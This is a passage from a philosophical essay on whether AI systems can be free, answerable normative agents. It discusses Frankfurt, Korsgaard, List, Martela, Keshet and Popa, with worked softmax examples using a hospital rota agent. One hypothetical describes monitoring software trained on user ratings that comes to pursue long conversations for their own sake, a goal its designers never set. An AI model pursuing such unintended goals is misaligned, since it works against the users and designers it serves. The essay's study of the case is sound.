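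Critics have replied that the example depends on how reliable the twitch is. If it guarantees the decision, Jones's decision was settled before he made it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is to blame. If it doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Frankfurt anticipated part of this objection, writing that the earlier phases of a decision must have some causal connection with the later ones, but that nothing need have determined the earlier phases themselves. Jones may then have had the alternative of not twitching, but if he doesn't control the twitch, that alternative is a poor basis for blaming him.

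Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, not obligation, but anyone who finds Jones blameworthy for a wrong action still has to reject a premise of the argument from "ought" to "can". One option is that "ought" implies only a general ability to refrain. Jones knows how to refrain, has no compulsion and has presumably refrained on other days, and Black's presence changes none of that. But a lifeguard in chains also keeps her general ability to swim, and nobody thinks she ought to swim out. The best reply is that the chains are why she stays on the shore, whereas Black's presence is not why Jones acts. This reply is reasonable, but it complicates the principle, and whether blame requires alternatives remains disputed.

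The case of guidance is clearer. The pharmacist's locked cabinet seemed to show that guidance requires some ability to do otherwise. Suppose instead that the cabinet is open and locks only if it detects a hand reaching for more than the limit. The pharmacist, who doesn't know this, finds the dose too high and rings the doctor, as before. She could not have dispensed too much, but the lock never closed, and the limit explains what she did. If even her decision must have no alternative, Black can replace the cabinet. Guidance therefore requires that the norm, rather than a barrier, explain the conduct, but it doesn't require that the agent could have acted otherwise.

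Susan Wolf's 1980 position lies between Frankfurt's and the traditional view. The Diversity Reading List's *Wolf, Susan. Asymmetrical freedom* sums it up in the slogan "To be free is to be determined by the Good". For Wolf, a person who does the right thing for the right reasons has the freedom that responsibility requires even if she could have done nothing else, while a person who does wrong has it only if she could have done otherwise. Suppose the swimmer who sees a child go under cares so much about the child's life that she is incapable of staying where she is. It would be strange to withhold praise from her for that reason. According to *Freedom and Reason*, Wolf asks why anyone would want to be capable of acting for reasons other than Goodness and Truth.

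Wolf can agree with Podschwadek about the hard-wired robot, because it would keep its rules whether or not they were good. They disagree about an agent that understands the reasons so well that it cannot act against them. Podschwadek's requirement that a praiseworthy agent could have acted differently would exclude this agent, and the example of the swimmer suggests that the requirement is too strict. Erasmus Mayr has since defended a restricted version of the asymmetry with a new argument based on the difference between a norm's role in making an action right and its role in guiding deliberation. He too concludes that responsibility for praiseworthy actions does not generally require the ability to do otherwise.

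Some critics object that Wolf has described acting responsibly, not being morally responsible. But the swimmer could give a justification if someone asked why she jumped in, and that is a large part of answerability. The argument from obligation thus supports premise 2 only for answerability and, at most, for wrong actions. An agent that always did right because it was right could be answerable for its conduct without ever being open to blame.

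### Freedom as the source of norms

Kant and Korsgaard connect norms with freedom differently, holding that a being has norms to follow because it is free. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, traces part of this idea to Kant's contrast between instinct and reason. Instinct directs an animal to particular things, such as its food. For Kant, reason is a critical faculty that lets people question whatever they are inclined to believe or do, rather than a superior instinct that supplies better answers. In his essay on the beginnings of human history, he imagined the first human being to discover reason standing at the edge of an abyss, facing an infinity of objects to desire and not knowing how to choose among them.

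Korsgaard developed the contrast into an argument. Someone who notices that she wants to stay in bed can ask whether to act on that desire. The strength of the desire doesn't answer her question, so she needs a reason. Reasons are general, because whatever counts in favour of staying in bed today would count again on any relevantly similar day. To act on a reason is therefore to act on a principle. No desire or outside authority can settle the principle for her, since she could ask whether to go along with that too, so she must give herself the principle. This self-legislation is the Kantian form of freedom in the third sense, the power to determine one's own ends.

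To "give herself" a principle could mean to invent it or to accept it after reflection. The first reading implies that the dose limit could not guide the pharmacist, since she did not invent it, but it does guide her. On the second reading, the principle's content can come from anywhere, including an employer or a textbook. The argument supports only this weaker reading, because stepping back rules out only that something settles the matter without her agreement.

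The argument also doesn't establish premise 2, because even if freedom gives rise to norms, other things might too. The child on the carpet follows the rule about shoes without having asked whether to accept it. Kant would say that such a rule binds her only on some condition, such as her wanting to please her parents, and that only a law she gives herself could bind her unconditionally. If so, the premise holds for moral obligation, but many norms, including those of chess and hospital rotas, aren't meant to bind unconditionally.

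Korsgaard explains that Kant derived morality from freedom in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* but freedom from morality in the later *Critique of Practical Reason*. She thinks the later argument is closer to the truth but that a full account needs elements of both. The direction of the argument matters for premise 2. If people know they are free only because they recognise that the moral law binds them, one can't determine whether norms bind a being by first checking whether it is free.

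Kant's idea of a holy will is a useful test for the claim that norms bind only the free. A holy will, such as God's, wills by its own nature exactly what the moral law requires, so it cannot do wrong. Kant held that the law is valid for such a will but that there are no imperatives for it, because "ought" expresses the constraint that a law places on a will that might not follow it. In a passage that Fix quotes and rejects, Korsgaard goes further and denies that one can conceive of reason as guiding a perfectly rational will unless that will can resist reason. Fix replies that reason can guide a perfectly rational human being, whom the world can still thwart. He declines to say much about an infinite being, except that it would have no capacities in his sense.

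Kant's distinction seems the most useful of these. A holy will acts as it does because of what the law requires, so the law guides it without obliging it. If being bound by a rule means being subject to an "ought", a system that cannot break the rule is not bound by it. The rule may still guide the system, depending on why the system cannot break it. The version of the rota software that excludes every week above 48 hours would have been just as incapable of exceeding 84 if a programmer had typed that number by mistake. A holy will could not follow a misprint in this way, because whatever makes the law right also makes the will follow it. The software's perfect compliance is therefore closer to that of the locked cabinet, although a system that could recognise the misprint would be a harder case.

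### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's larger project is a form of constitutivism, the attempt to derive norms from what it is to be an agent. In her version, action is self-constitution, meaning that a person makes herself into a unified agent instead of a collection of impulses by acting on principles. She argues that anyone who acts is thereby committed to taking the means to her ends and to acting on principles that could be universal laws. This view is attractive because it would end a regress. We justify most norms by appealing to another norm, which then needs its own justification. A norm that comes with agency itself would need no further norm to justify it.

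David Enoch replied in 2006 with the shmagency objection. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) explains it through chess, which also has a constitutive aim, since a person is playing chess only if she is trying to checkmate her opponent. If the building is about to collapse, she should leave, whatever the correct chess move is. The norms of chess matter to her only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that doesn't aim at self-constitution. If told that it therefore isn't an agent, the shmagent can reply that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". To answer it, Enoch argues, constitutivists need a reason to be an agent, which the nature of agency alone cannot supply.

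In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) answers that agency differs from chess in two respects. It has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, because playing chess, giving it up and taking up something else are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection. A chess player can step outside the game to ask whether to play, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which only agents do. Even a person considering suicide acts as an agent while she deliberates. The shmagent can therefore challenge the constitutivist only by arguing, which would make it an agent.

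Silverstein also defends constitutivism but thinks that "inescapable" is the wrong word, because people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. Having to act in order to leave agency intentionally does not make it inescapable. He also has to do something in his office in order to leave it, and his office is "not Alcatraz". Enoch further objects to the appeal to inescapability because normative questions seem out of place where there are no alternatives. If I am falling from a great height and can do nothing about it, there is no point in asking whether I should be falling.

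Silverstein separates two questions. The first is whether to suspend one's agency, which agents often have good reason to ask, for example when they consider a general anaesthetic. The norms of agency can answer it, sometimes in favour of suspension. The second is asked from outside agency altogether. Silverstein argues that it makes no sense to ask for reasons from there, so constitutivism leaves nothing unanswered. This seems right about the shmagent as an opponent in an argument, but it shows only that anyone who asks for reasons is subject to the norms that come with asking, and these may be few.

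A second charge, which Walden credits to Evan Tiffany, is that constitutivists switch between two notions of agency. They use a very general notion to argue that nobody can avoid being an agent, then derive particular norms from a more demanding kind of agency, which people can avoid. A shoplifter who watches the guards, picks her moment and hides the goods in a pram is an agent in the general sense, because she responds to reasons and takes the means to her end. But this doesn't commit her to acting only on principles that everybody could follow. To reach that commitment, Korsgaard needs an agent who aims to constitute herself through universal principles, and the shoplifter can ask why she should be that kind of agent.

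Ferrero's defence doesn't answer this charge of equivocation, and he says he will not discuss whether substantive norms follow from agency. He understands agency fairly generally, as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons and to ask for and give them. In the constitutivists' favour, Walden notes that a charge of equivocation applies to one argument at a time, so a better argument might still succeed. He also discusses a more radical doubt from Elijah Millgram, who compares theories of action to styles of computer programming. Nobody thinks programs must have one particular style, since programmers invented the styles to solve problems. If forms of agency are also inventions, agency may have no fixed nature from which to derive anything. Walden concludes that agency has a nature that people can go on contesting, much as they contest what counts as art. He thinks this undermines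 traditional constitutivism but leaves room for another way of pursuing the same programme.

The equivocation charge also weakens premise 2. If "normative agent" means a being that gives itself universal laws, the premise is true almost by definition, but it doesn't apply to the shoplifter, the child on the carpet or anything else that norms might guide in a less demanding way. The Kantian argument survives only as a claim about answerability. People can properly ask someone to justify what she did only if she can consider her reasons and act on what she concludes, which requires the ability to step back that Korsgaard describes. Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, reaches a compatible conclusion by examining cases of disordered agency. Korsgaard's constitutive norms seem neither necessary nor sufficient to account for these cases, Berdini finds, but the cases support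 her view of responsibility as a relation in which people answer to one another.

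## Can an AI system be free in the required sense?

Answerability seems to require an ability to step back and act on reasons, but the debate about machines has mostly concerned a different kind of freedom. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) reviews the arguments about whether machines can be moral agents and finds that participants in the debate hardly discuss whether free will is compatible with determinism. The participants assume that humans have free will and ask whether a machine could be the source of its own actions as humans are. Some say this is impossible, while others, such as James Moor, think future machines might be capable of it.

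Deborah Johnson, one of the main sceptics, argues that computer systems will always be products of human decisions, however independently they behave. Behdadi and Munthe reply by comparing machines to children, whose parents contribute their DNA and much of their early instruction. If being designed and taught disqualifies machines, it seems to disqualify people too, and people are the standard example of moral agents. Critics who relax the condition to include people will find it hard to exclude all machines. The comparison isn't exact, because parents don't select a child's genes to perform a task, but that difference concerns where goals come from, not whether the child or the machine can choose.

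Johnson also writes that human behaviour is non-deterministic and that morality and accountability are coherent only because of this "mysterious" aspect. Behdadi and Munthe point out that engineers might build the same aspect into a machine. If randomness is enough, engineers have already done so, since language models usually select words partly at random. Behdadi and Munthe think critics would do better to require moral competence, which people might have and machines might lack, but they leave open whether anyone can describe this requirement convincingly.

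### List's three conditions

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, takes up the question about determinism that this debate mostly skipped. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets out three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will:

- *Intentional agency.* The system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* It can take more than one course of action.
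- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The conditions match distinctions that judges draw. Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three, unlike someone who causes harm while sleepwalking. No judge requires that the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or that she created her own character, so List doesn't either. Unlike Frankfurt, he still requires alternatives. Martin Luther allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats this as a free act without alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

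To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List adapts Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of explaining and predicting a thing by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that people can usefully and extensively predict this way. List treats the strategy's success only as evidence, much as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity is real.

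The evidence for intentional agency in AI is mixed. A language model may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that no stable belief lies behind them. List responds by citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate map of the world helps with many tasks, including predicting text. They argue that training might therefore produce internal states that work as beliefs, even though this was not its aim. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode coordinates in space and time. These findings are evidence about beliefs, or something like them, much more than about desires.

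On List's test, an intention causally controls an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would have acted again with the same intention in similar circumstances. When List votes in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" explains why his arm goes up. The exact state of his neurons is a worse explanation, because a slightly different state would have raised the arm too. One could test the rota agent in a similar way. If the hospital changed the agent's goal from low cost to short journeys for staff, and the agent's bookings changed to match, that would be some evidence that its goals control what it does.

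### Possibilities at the level of agents

Alternative possibilities seem the hardest condition for a computer to meet, because a deterministic program in a given state can do only one thing next. List answers that what is possible depends on how much detail one holds fixed. A computer performs vast numbers of binary operations at the micro-level, while at the macro-level it represents its surroundings and pursues goals.

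Suppose two nurses would cost the same for an empty shift, and nothing in the rota agent's goals or information favours either. Which one it messages depends on the order of their records in memory. Let *M* be the agent's macro-state, meaning its goals and information, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be two micro-states that both realise *M* but hold the records in a different order. Given $m_1$, the agent can only message the first nurse, and given $m_2$, only the second. Given *M* alone, it could message either. List holds that free will concerns what is possible given the macro-state, because choices and goals exist only at the macro-level. On his view, a program can be deterministic in its code and still have more than one action open to it as an agent.

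List also argues that explanations in terms of goals presuppose alternatives. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter could choose between parties, considered them and picked one. He concludes that if the best explanation of an AI system has the same form, the system has alternatives too.

This is the weakest part of List's case. *M* leaves both messages open only because it omits the order of the records, which the agent doesn't control. A tossed coin can likewise land heads or tails if we ignore exactly how it spins. List would reply, correctly, that the coin isn't an agent, but it is unclear why this sort of openness should become a kind of freedom when an agent has it. His own example of a predictable choice raises another difficulty. He dislikes alcohol, and his friends can predict that he will order something else, yet he says that he could order wine. If his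 macro-state includes a firm dislike of wine, there may be no micro-state compatible with it that leads to his ordering wine.

Goal-based explanations may also presuppose less than List thinks. To explain a chess program's move, one needs to know that the rules allowed other moves and that the program rated them lower. The program would therefore have moved differently if it had rated the moves differently, which is a conditional ability to do otherwise. That may be enough for answerability. Anyone who thinks determinism excuses people will disagree, but will have to excuse both machines and people.

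List denies that a chess computer has free will because it can be described equally well as a function from positions to moves, and he attributes free will only where an explanation in terms of choice is clearly better. The 2024 draft of *Can AI systems have free will?* set a stricter standard, requiring such an explanation to be indispensable. Even the published standard depends partly on who is doing the explaining. A system could qualify because it is too complex for any other explanation to be practical, then stop qualifying when engineers find a simpler description of its computations, although nothing in the system has changed. List can reply that the engineers would have discovered that the system was never free, but then he needs to say more about what the explanations are evidence of. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of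 List, calls his framework pragmatist, a label that fits his test better than his claim that free will is a real capacity.

List deals more easily with the objection that many AI systems act only when prompted. He says that such a system exercises free will only during its active phases, and compares it to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for the winter. He also doesn't require consciousness, since he defines free will by what an outside observer could in principle establish.

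List concludes that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people might expect, but he doesn't settle whether any current system has it. Free will alone also wouldn't make a system morally responsible. List says great apes probably meet his three conditions, but animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. If he is right, an AI system could satisfy premise 2 of the argument from assigned goals without being morally responsible for anything.

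### Voyager and the assassin drone

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applies List's theory to particular systems and reaches a bolder conclusion. His paper *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) argues that agents based on large language models have "functional free will" (abstract in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*). He requires goal-directed agency, genuine choice and control over one's actions, which are List's conditions in slightly different words.

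Martela's two examples are Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Such agents combine a language model with units for memory, planning and execution. They set their own goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics in response to feedback. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain what Voyager and Spitenik do is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

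Martela calls free will "functional" when an observer has to assume it to understand and predict a system. The term covers neither consciousness nor what he calls physical free will, in which intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect. List objects to this division because it suggests that functional free will is a lesser version of something else. In List's view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical version for it to fall short of.

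The example of Spitenik can show only that a drone would qualify if it worked as Martela describes. Voyager is real, but calling choice the "only viable" explanation of its behaviour is too strong. An engineer could explain some of its failures by a missing entry in its memory, without mentioning choice. Doctors explain some human lapses in the same way, so this doesn't refute Martela, but he still needs to show that the explanation in terms of choice is better. Like List, he denies that free will is sufficient for moral responsibility.

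Formosa and colleagues set a higher standard for genuine choice. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. His options are too meagre for him to direct his own life. Formosa and colleagues conclude that autonomy requires a range of meaningful options and values that the agent has critically endorsed, and that current AI systems have neither. But having few options only limits what someone can be answerable for; it doesn't remove answerability altogether. If a second prisoner were asleep in the pit and the man drank his water too, the second prisoner could rightly demand an explanation.

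### Keshet's argument

Keshet denies that transformer-based systems, which include most large language models, have free will in any sense that matters to responsibility. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute its actions to itself.
3. Agency of this kind constitutes the free will that is relevant to responsibility.
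4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and self-attribution, and therefore lack this free will.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Premise 1 concerns answerability, and premise 2 concerns intentionality and self-attribution. Intentionality is the property of being about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and it means something to her. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Self-attribution is the ability to take an action as one's own, as when someone recognises that she has broken her promise.

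According to Premise 3, free will consists of acting for reasons, owning one's actions and controlling them. Free will in this sense doesn't require indeterminism, so Keshet and List agree that deterministic hardware is no obstacle in itself. The conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on this premise. If responsibility requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attribution, and the systems have neither, the conclusion follows whether or not we call the missing capacities "free will".

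That leaves premise 4, which Keshet supports partly with claims about randomness and partly with claims about meaning.

### One request, two answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the distribution flatter or sharper. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

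Suppose a nurse asks the rota agent to approve a swap that would take her to 52 hours. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent has only two possible continuations, "decline" with a score of 1 and "approve" with a score of 0.

| Temperature | Decline | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

Out of a hundred such requests, the agent would approve about 27 at a temperature of 1 and about 12 at a temperature of 0.5. In the limit as the temperature approaches 0, which engineers call greedy decoding, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the agent always declines.

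Keshet is right that randomness adds indeterminacy but not authorship. If having more than one possible outcome were enough for freedom, the hospital could take away the agent's freedom by setting the temperature to 0 and restore it by turning the temperature up. That is hard to believe, since temperature does not change how the model scores the two answers. It also follows from Keshet's point that a random step could not supply Johnson's mysterious ingredient.

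The claim that sampling is not choosing defeats one argument for machine freedom, but it does not show that the system is unfree. Keshet's verdict is the same under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw.

Temperature shouldn't affect whether a system meets List's condition about alternatives, because he looks for those at the level of agents. But it can affect whether the system meets his condition about causal control. If List raised his arm on only 73 per cent of the occasions when he intended to vote "yes", his intention would control his arm rather badly. If the rota agent has the goal of keeping to the 48-hour limit and approves the swap 27 times in a hundred, its goal often fails to make the difference to what it does. So on List's account, more randomness would tend to mean less freedom, though this depends on where the randomness comes in. A person who tosses a coin to choose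 between two restaurants, and then walks to the one she picked, is still in control of where she goes. A model that samples a plan and then reliably carries it out is in a similar position.

The example covers a single step, but each token becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate its next scores, so a different temperature can lead to a different line of reasoning and a very different result. Temperature can therefore affect how reliably a system sticks to its goals, but not whether it has goals or understands them.

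Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. In a technique called self-consistency, the model produces several answers and the software picks the most common one. With the scores above, if the rota agent produces five independent answers at a temperature of 1, the probability that most of them are "decline" is about 0.88, almost the same as for a single answer at a temperature of 0.5. Since lowering the temperature has nearly the same effect as the vote, Keshet seems right that the vote isn't deliberation.

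Step-by-step reasoning is harder to dismiss. Suppose the agent first writes "this would take her to 52 hours", and the score for "decline" then rises from 1 to 4. At a temperature of 1, the probability of declining rises from 0.73 to 0.98. The softmax function is the same, but a fact that counts against the swap has changed the result. Keshet would reply that the model doesn't recognise the fact as a reason. This reply may be correct, but it depends on the claims about meaning, and the statistics of sampling don't support it.

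### Does anything mean something to the system?

The conclusion therefore rests on the claim that transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and self-attribution. Keshet argues that training teaches a model to predict the next token in human text, an objective that contains nothing about meaning or truth. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning of their own if only other symbols define them. Keshet thinks that both problems apply to language models, and that models which also process images or sound remain poorly grounded because text dominates their output.

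The argument from training is not very strong. Levinstein and Herrmann's point applies here too, since a process that rewards only good predictions could still produce states that represent the world. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. It says that sampling plays no part, but developers now often follow the initial training with reinforcement learning, which has the model sample its own answers and rewards the good ones. These objections don't show that the answers mean anything to the model, only that the training objective alone doesn't rule it out. Dennett makes a similar point about people, who consist of trillions of mindless cells.

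Keshet has a good reply to anyone who draws List's conclusion from this. Treating a system as if it had beliefs may help people predict it, but that doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. List's claim that successful explanations are evidence is only a partial answer. They may be evidence that some internal state functions as a belief, but they are evidence of intrinsic intentionality only if functioning as a belief is all there is to being one, as functionalists think and Keshet denies.

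But Keshet should explain what brains have that transformers lack, because the paper is neutral about the metaphysical basis of intrinsic intentionality and accepts that a physical system could have it. Keshet instead says that there is no evidence of comprehension in these systems, which is a weaker claim than premise 4's assertion that they lack intentionality.

Keshet's claim that a model cannot reconcile contradictory answers or treat either as authoritative is easier to check. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them. One could show it both answers, ask which it stands by, and see whether it keeps to that choice in later cases. If it did so reliably, it would show at least the behavior that a commitment involves. Keshet would call this a simulation, but that objection would rest entirely on the claim that the model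 lacks intrinsic intentionality, which no such test can settle.

Keshet's account gives little support to the argument from assigned goals. An AI system could have free will in List's sense, so premise 2 would not exclude such systems in principle. Current language models lack free will in Keshet's sense, but only because nothing means anything to them. If that is true, it is enough to show that they are not answerable, without the argument about freedom and assigned goals.

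## Must a normative agent choose its own goals?

An AI system could meet List's conditions for free will and still spend all its time on goals that people gave it. Such a system is open to the complaint that Barandiaran and Moreno made about the thermostat, that its purpose is not its own. As an argument about answerability, the complaint runs as follows:

1. An agent is answerable for pursuing a final goal only if the goal is its own.
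2. A final goal is an agent's own only if the agent chose it.
3. AI systems do not choose their final goals, because people assign them.
4. Therefore AI systems are not answerable for pursuing their final goals.

Premise 1 is plausible. If a hypnotist makes someone want to steal from a till, the desire is in some sense not her own, and people would hesitate to blame her. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Premise 3 seems to be a factual claim about how engineers happen to build AI systems, though some philosophers think it follows from what an AI system is.

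### Human goals in artificial agents

Elena Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, defends a version of premise 3. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It learns for itself which messages are warning signs, and when the signs are ambiguous it overestimates the risk of self-harm and urges the user to seek help. Although no programmer wrote down every case, erring on the side of caution makes sense only because the designers gave the software the goal of getting vulnerable people to seek help. Popa accepts that a system may set goals of its own, but she argues that these will be sub-goals that serve the designers' goals.

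She extends the point to artificial life. An animal's goals include survival and reproduction, which no designer gave it. Scientists might build organisms that could reproduce because this was cheaper than making each generation from scratch, and the offspring would then exist to serve a research project.

One might object that programmers don't really make a system's decisions. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, points out that a chess program can beat its own programmers, who could not have determined its next move. This is a good reason to credit the program with its moves, but not with the goal of winning. Misselhorn explicitly says that machine autonomy means operating without outside intervention, not setting one's own ends in Kant's sense.

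Popa concludes that AI systems can have minimal agency but no moral responsibility. She borrows Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency but drops their requirement that the norm come from the system itself. For Popa, it is enough that the system behaves as if following a goal, even though the goal belongs to the people who designed and approved it.

Her argument about responsibility is a reply to Andreas Matthias, who worried that nobody would be responsible for what learning machines do, since nobody can predict or control each step. Suppose a Mars rover learns its own way of getting around and drives into a hole. No engineer chose the route, but the engineers wanted the rover to explore, and the fall prevents that. They can take responsibility for a design that failed to allow for holes. Or suppose a robot toy learns to entertain a child by racing around the flat, and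 knocks the child over. The toy did what its makers intended, but they should also have made it safe.

These cases show that people remain responsible when a machine learns, but they leave open whether the machine is responsible as well. Popa writes that only humans are responsible because they set the goals, but that principle would excuse the nurse who falsifies a record on her manager's orders. Popa could reply that the nurse made the manager's goal her own when she went along with it. That is surely right, but then responsibility depends on whether an agent has adopted a goal, not on who first thought of it.

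A system might also end up with a goal that nobody assigned. Suppose the developers train the monitoring software on conversations that users rated as helpful, the longest ones got the best ratings, and the software comes to pursue long conversations for their own sake. Popa would rightly call this a failure measured against the designers' goal, but the goal the software actually pursues would belong to no human being. Premise 3 would then be false as stated, even though the software still would not have chosen anything. A defender of the argument should therefore drop the claim that people assigned the system's goals and argue only that the system did not choose them.

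### Engineered values

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä give the most developed argument that machines cannot adopt goals in the way people do. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they maintain that robots, as products of engineering, cannot have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility needs. They had set out the reasoning in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They suppose that a robot has consciousness and emotions and can reflect critically on its values, and they argue that it still might not be responsible, because of how it came by these capacities. Their argument thus avoids the usual exchange, in which sceptics name a capacity that robots lack and engineers promise to add it.

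They rely on a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He has psychologists find out what drives Ann, then has brainwashers remove Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it, and approves of her values when she reflects on them. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, autonomy depends on how an agent acquired its values.

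Mele explains the difference in terms of compulsion. A *pro-attitude* is any favourable attitude, such as a desire, a value or a preference. If a person is compelled to have a pro-attitude and did not arrange the compulsion herself, she does not have it authentically. She is compelled only if she cannot shed the attitude, meaning that her psychology prevents her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. The brainwashers overrode Beth's earlier values, but Mele thinks values can be compelled without this. If a devil created an agent with values the agent could not shed, those values would be compelled too.

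Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots resemble the devil's creature. Learning doesn't change this, in their view, because a robot needs an objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour, and the robot learns to raise its score. They treat the reward function as a pro-attitude that the robot cannot shed, and conclude that the robot is not responsible for any action rooted in it.

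Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son whose tyrannical father brings him up to be a soldier, and who becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he grows uneasy, goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly all his old values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that one can even imagine this story about a robot.

The argument depends on the claim that a system cannot shed engineered values, but this does not follow from the values being engineered. A reward function is also a doubtful example of a value. Developers commonly use one to adjust a system during training and then stop computing it, so the system goes on to pursue whatever goals training produced. Whether it could shed those goals depends on the particular system.

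Hakli and Mäkelä also say, following Mele, that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent, which makes their argument harder to confine to robots. Nobody chooses to dislike agony, and hardly anyone could stop. Many parents could not stop loving their children if they tried. If an unsheddable attitude always removed responsibility for the actions rooted in it, a father who pushed another child off a crowded lifeboat to make room for his own would not be responsible for doing so. Hakli and Mäkelä can reply that people are able to shed most of their other values, as the soldier's son did. But then people and robots differ in how much they can revise their values, and engineering matters only if it reduces that ability.

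### Choosing a worthwhile life

The term "normative agency" is also used in the theory of human rights, where it sets a very high standard for choosing goals. James Griffin's *On Human Rights* (2008) grounds human rights in normative agency, which it defines as "our capacity to choose and to pursue our conception of a worthwhile life" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On Human Rights*). A nurse exercises this capacity when she decides that a life spent looking after the sick is better than a richer one, and then lives that way. The rota agent falls far short of this standard because it has no view on whether filling shifts is worthwhile, even if it finds ingenious ways to fill them.

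According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Griffin on Human Rights*, Griffin requires only that a person be able to form a conception of a worthwhile life and put it into practice, not that they succeed. He distinguishes this "more austere life of normative agency" from a flourishing life.

Even so, many human beings fail the test. Infants and people in a permanent vegetative state have no conception of a worthwhile life. According to a review in The Spectator, Griffin would still restrict human rights to normative agents, with "no exceptions", to stop the inflation of rights claims. Critics find this too strict. *The Languages of Rights and of Human Rights* (2010) raises the case of people trapped in bodies that no longer function, who might form a conception of a worthwhile life but be unable to pursue it.

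Griffin has replied that critics who single out normative agency neglect the other two parts of his account of personhood, and that he means to protect only the austere life, not the flourishing one. He can add that adults may have weighty duties to infants even if infants have no rights. The Spectator's reviewer remarks on this basis that "Griffin is no Herod". This last reply answers the charge of callousness but does less to address the case of the trapped person, since a low threshold still excludes anyone who falls below it.

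Griffin set his standard to decide who holds human rights. This matters for the argument about machines because whom norms can guide and who must answer for breaking them are separate questions. The child who goes back to take off her shoes has no conception of a worthwhile life, yet the rule guides her. A ten-year-old who torments a classmate may not have such a conception either, but her teacher can properly ask her why she did it and expect a better answer than a toddler could give. These cases suggest that the capacity Griffin describes isn't necessary for being answerable, though it may be sufficient.

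His definition also leaves open what it takes to *choose* a conception of a worthwhile life. If a person must also have chosen the values that guided her choice, perhaps nobody qualifies.

### The regress of standards

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can completely choose their own goals. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally. Strawson says they are therefore truly responsible for the act only if they are truly responsible for how they are, at least in the respects that led to it, and this requires having chosen to be that way. But nobody can make a reasoned choice without some principles of choice, such as values, preferences or ideals. To be responsible for the result, they must have chosen those principles too, which they could have done only with earlier principles.

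Applied to a final goal *G*, the argument gives a series,

$$G \leftarrow P_1 \leftarrow P_2 \leftarrow P_3 \leftarrow \cdots$$

in which each arrow means "chosen in the light of". If the series stops, it stops at a standard the agent did not choose. If it never stops, the agent must have made infinitely many choices, which no finite being can do. One might try to bend it into a circle, with *P*₃ chosen in the light of *P*₁. But *P*₁ was itself chosen in the light of *P*₂, and *P*₂ in the light of *P*₃, so the agent would have had to use each standard before she had it.

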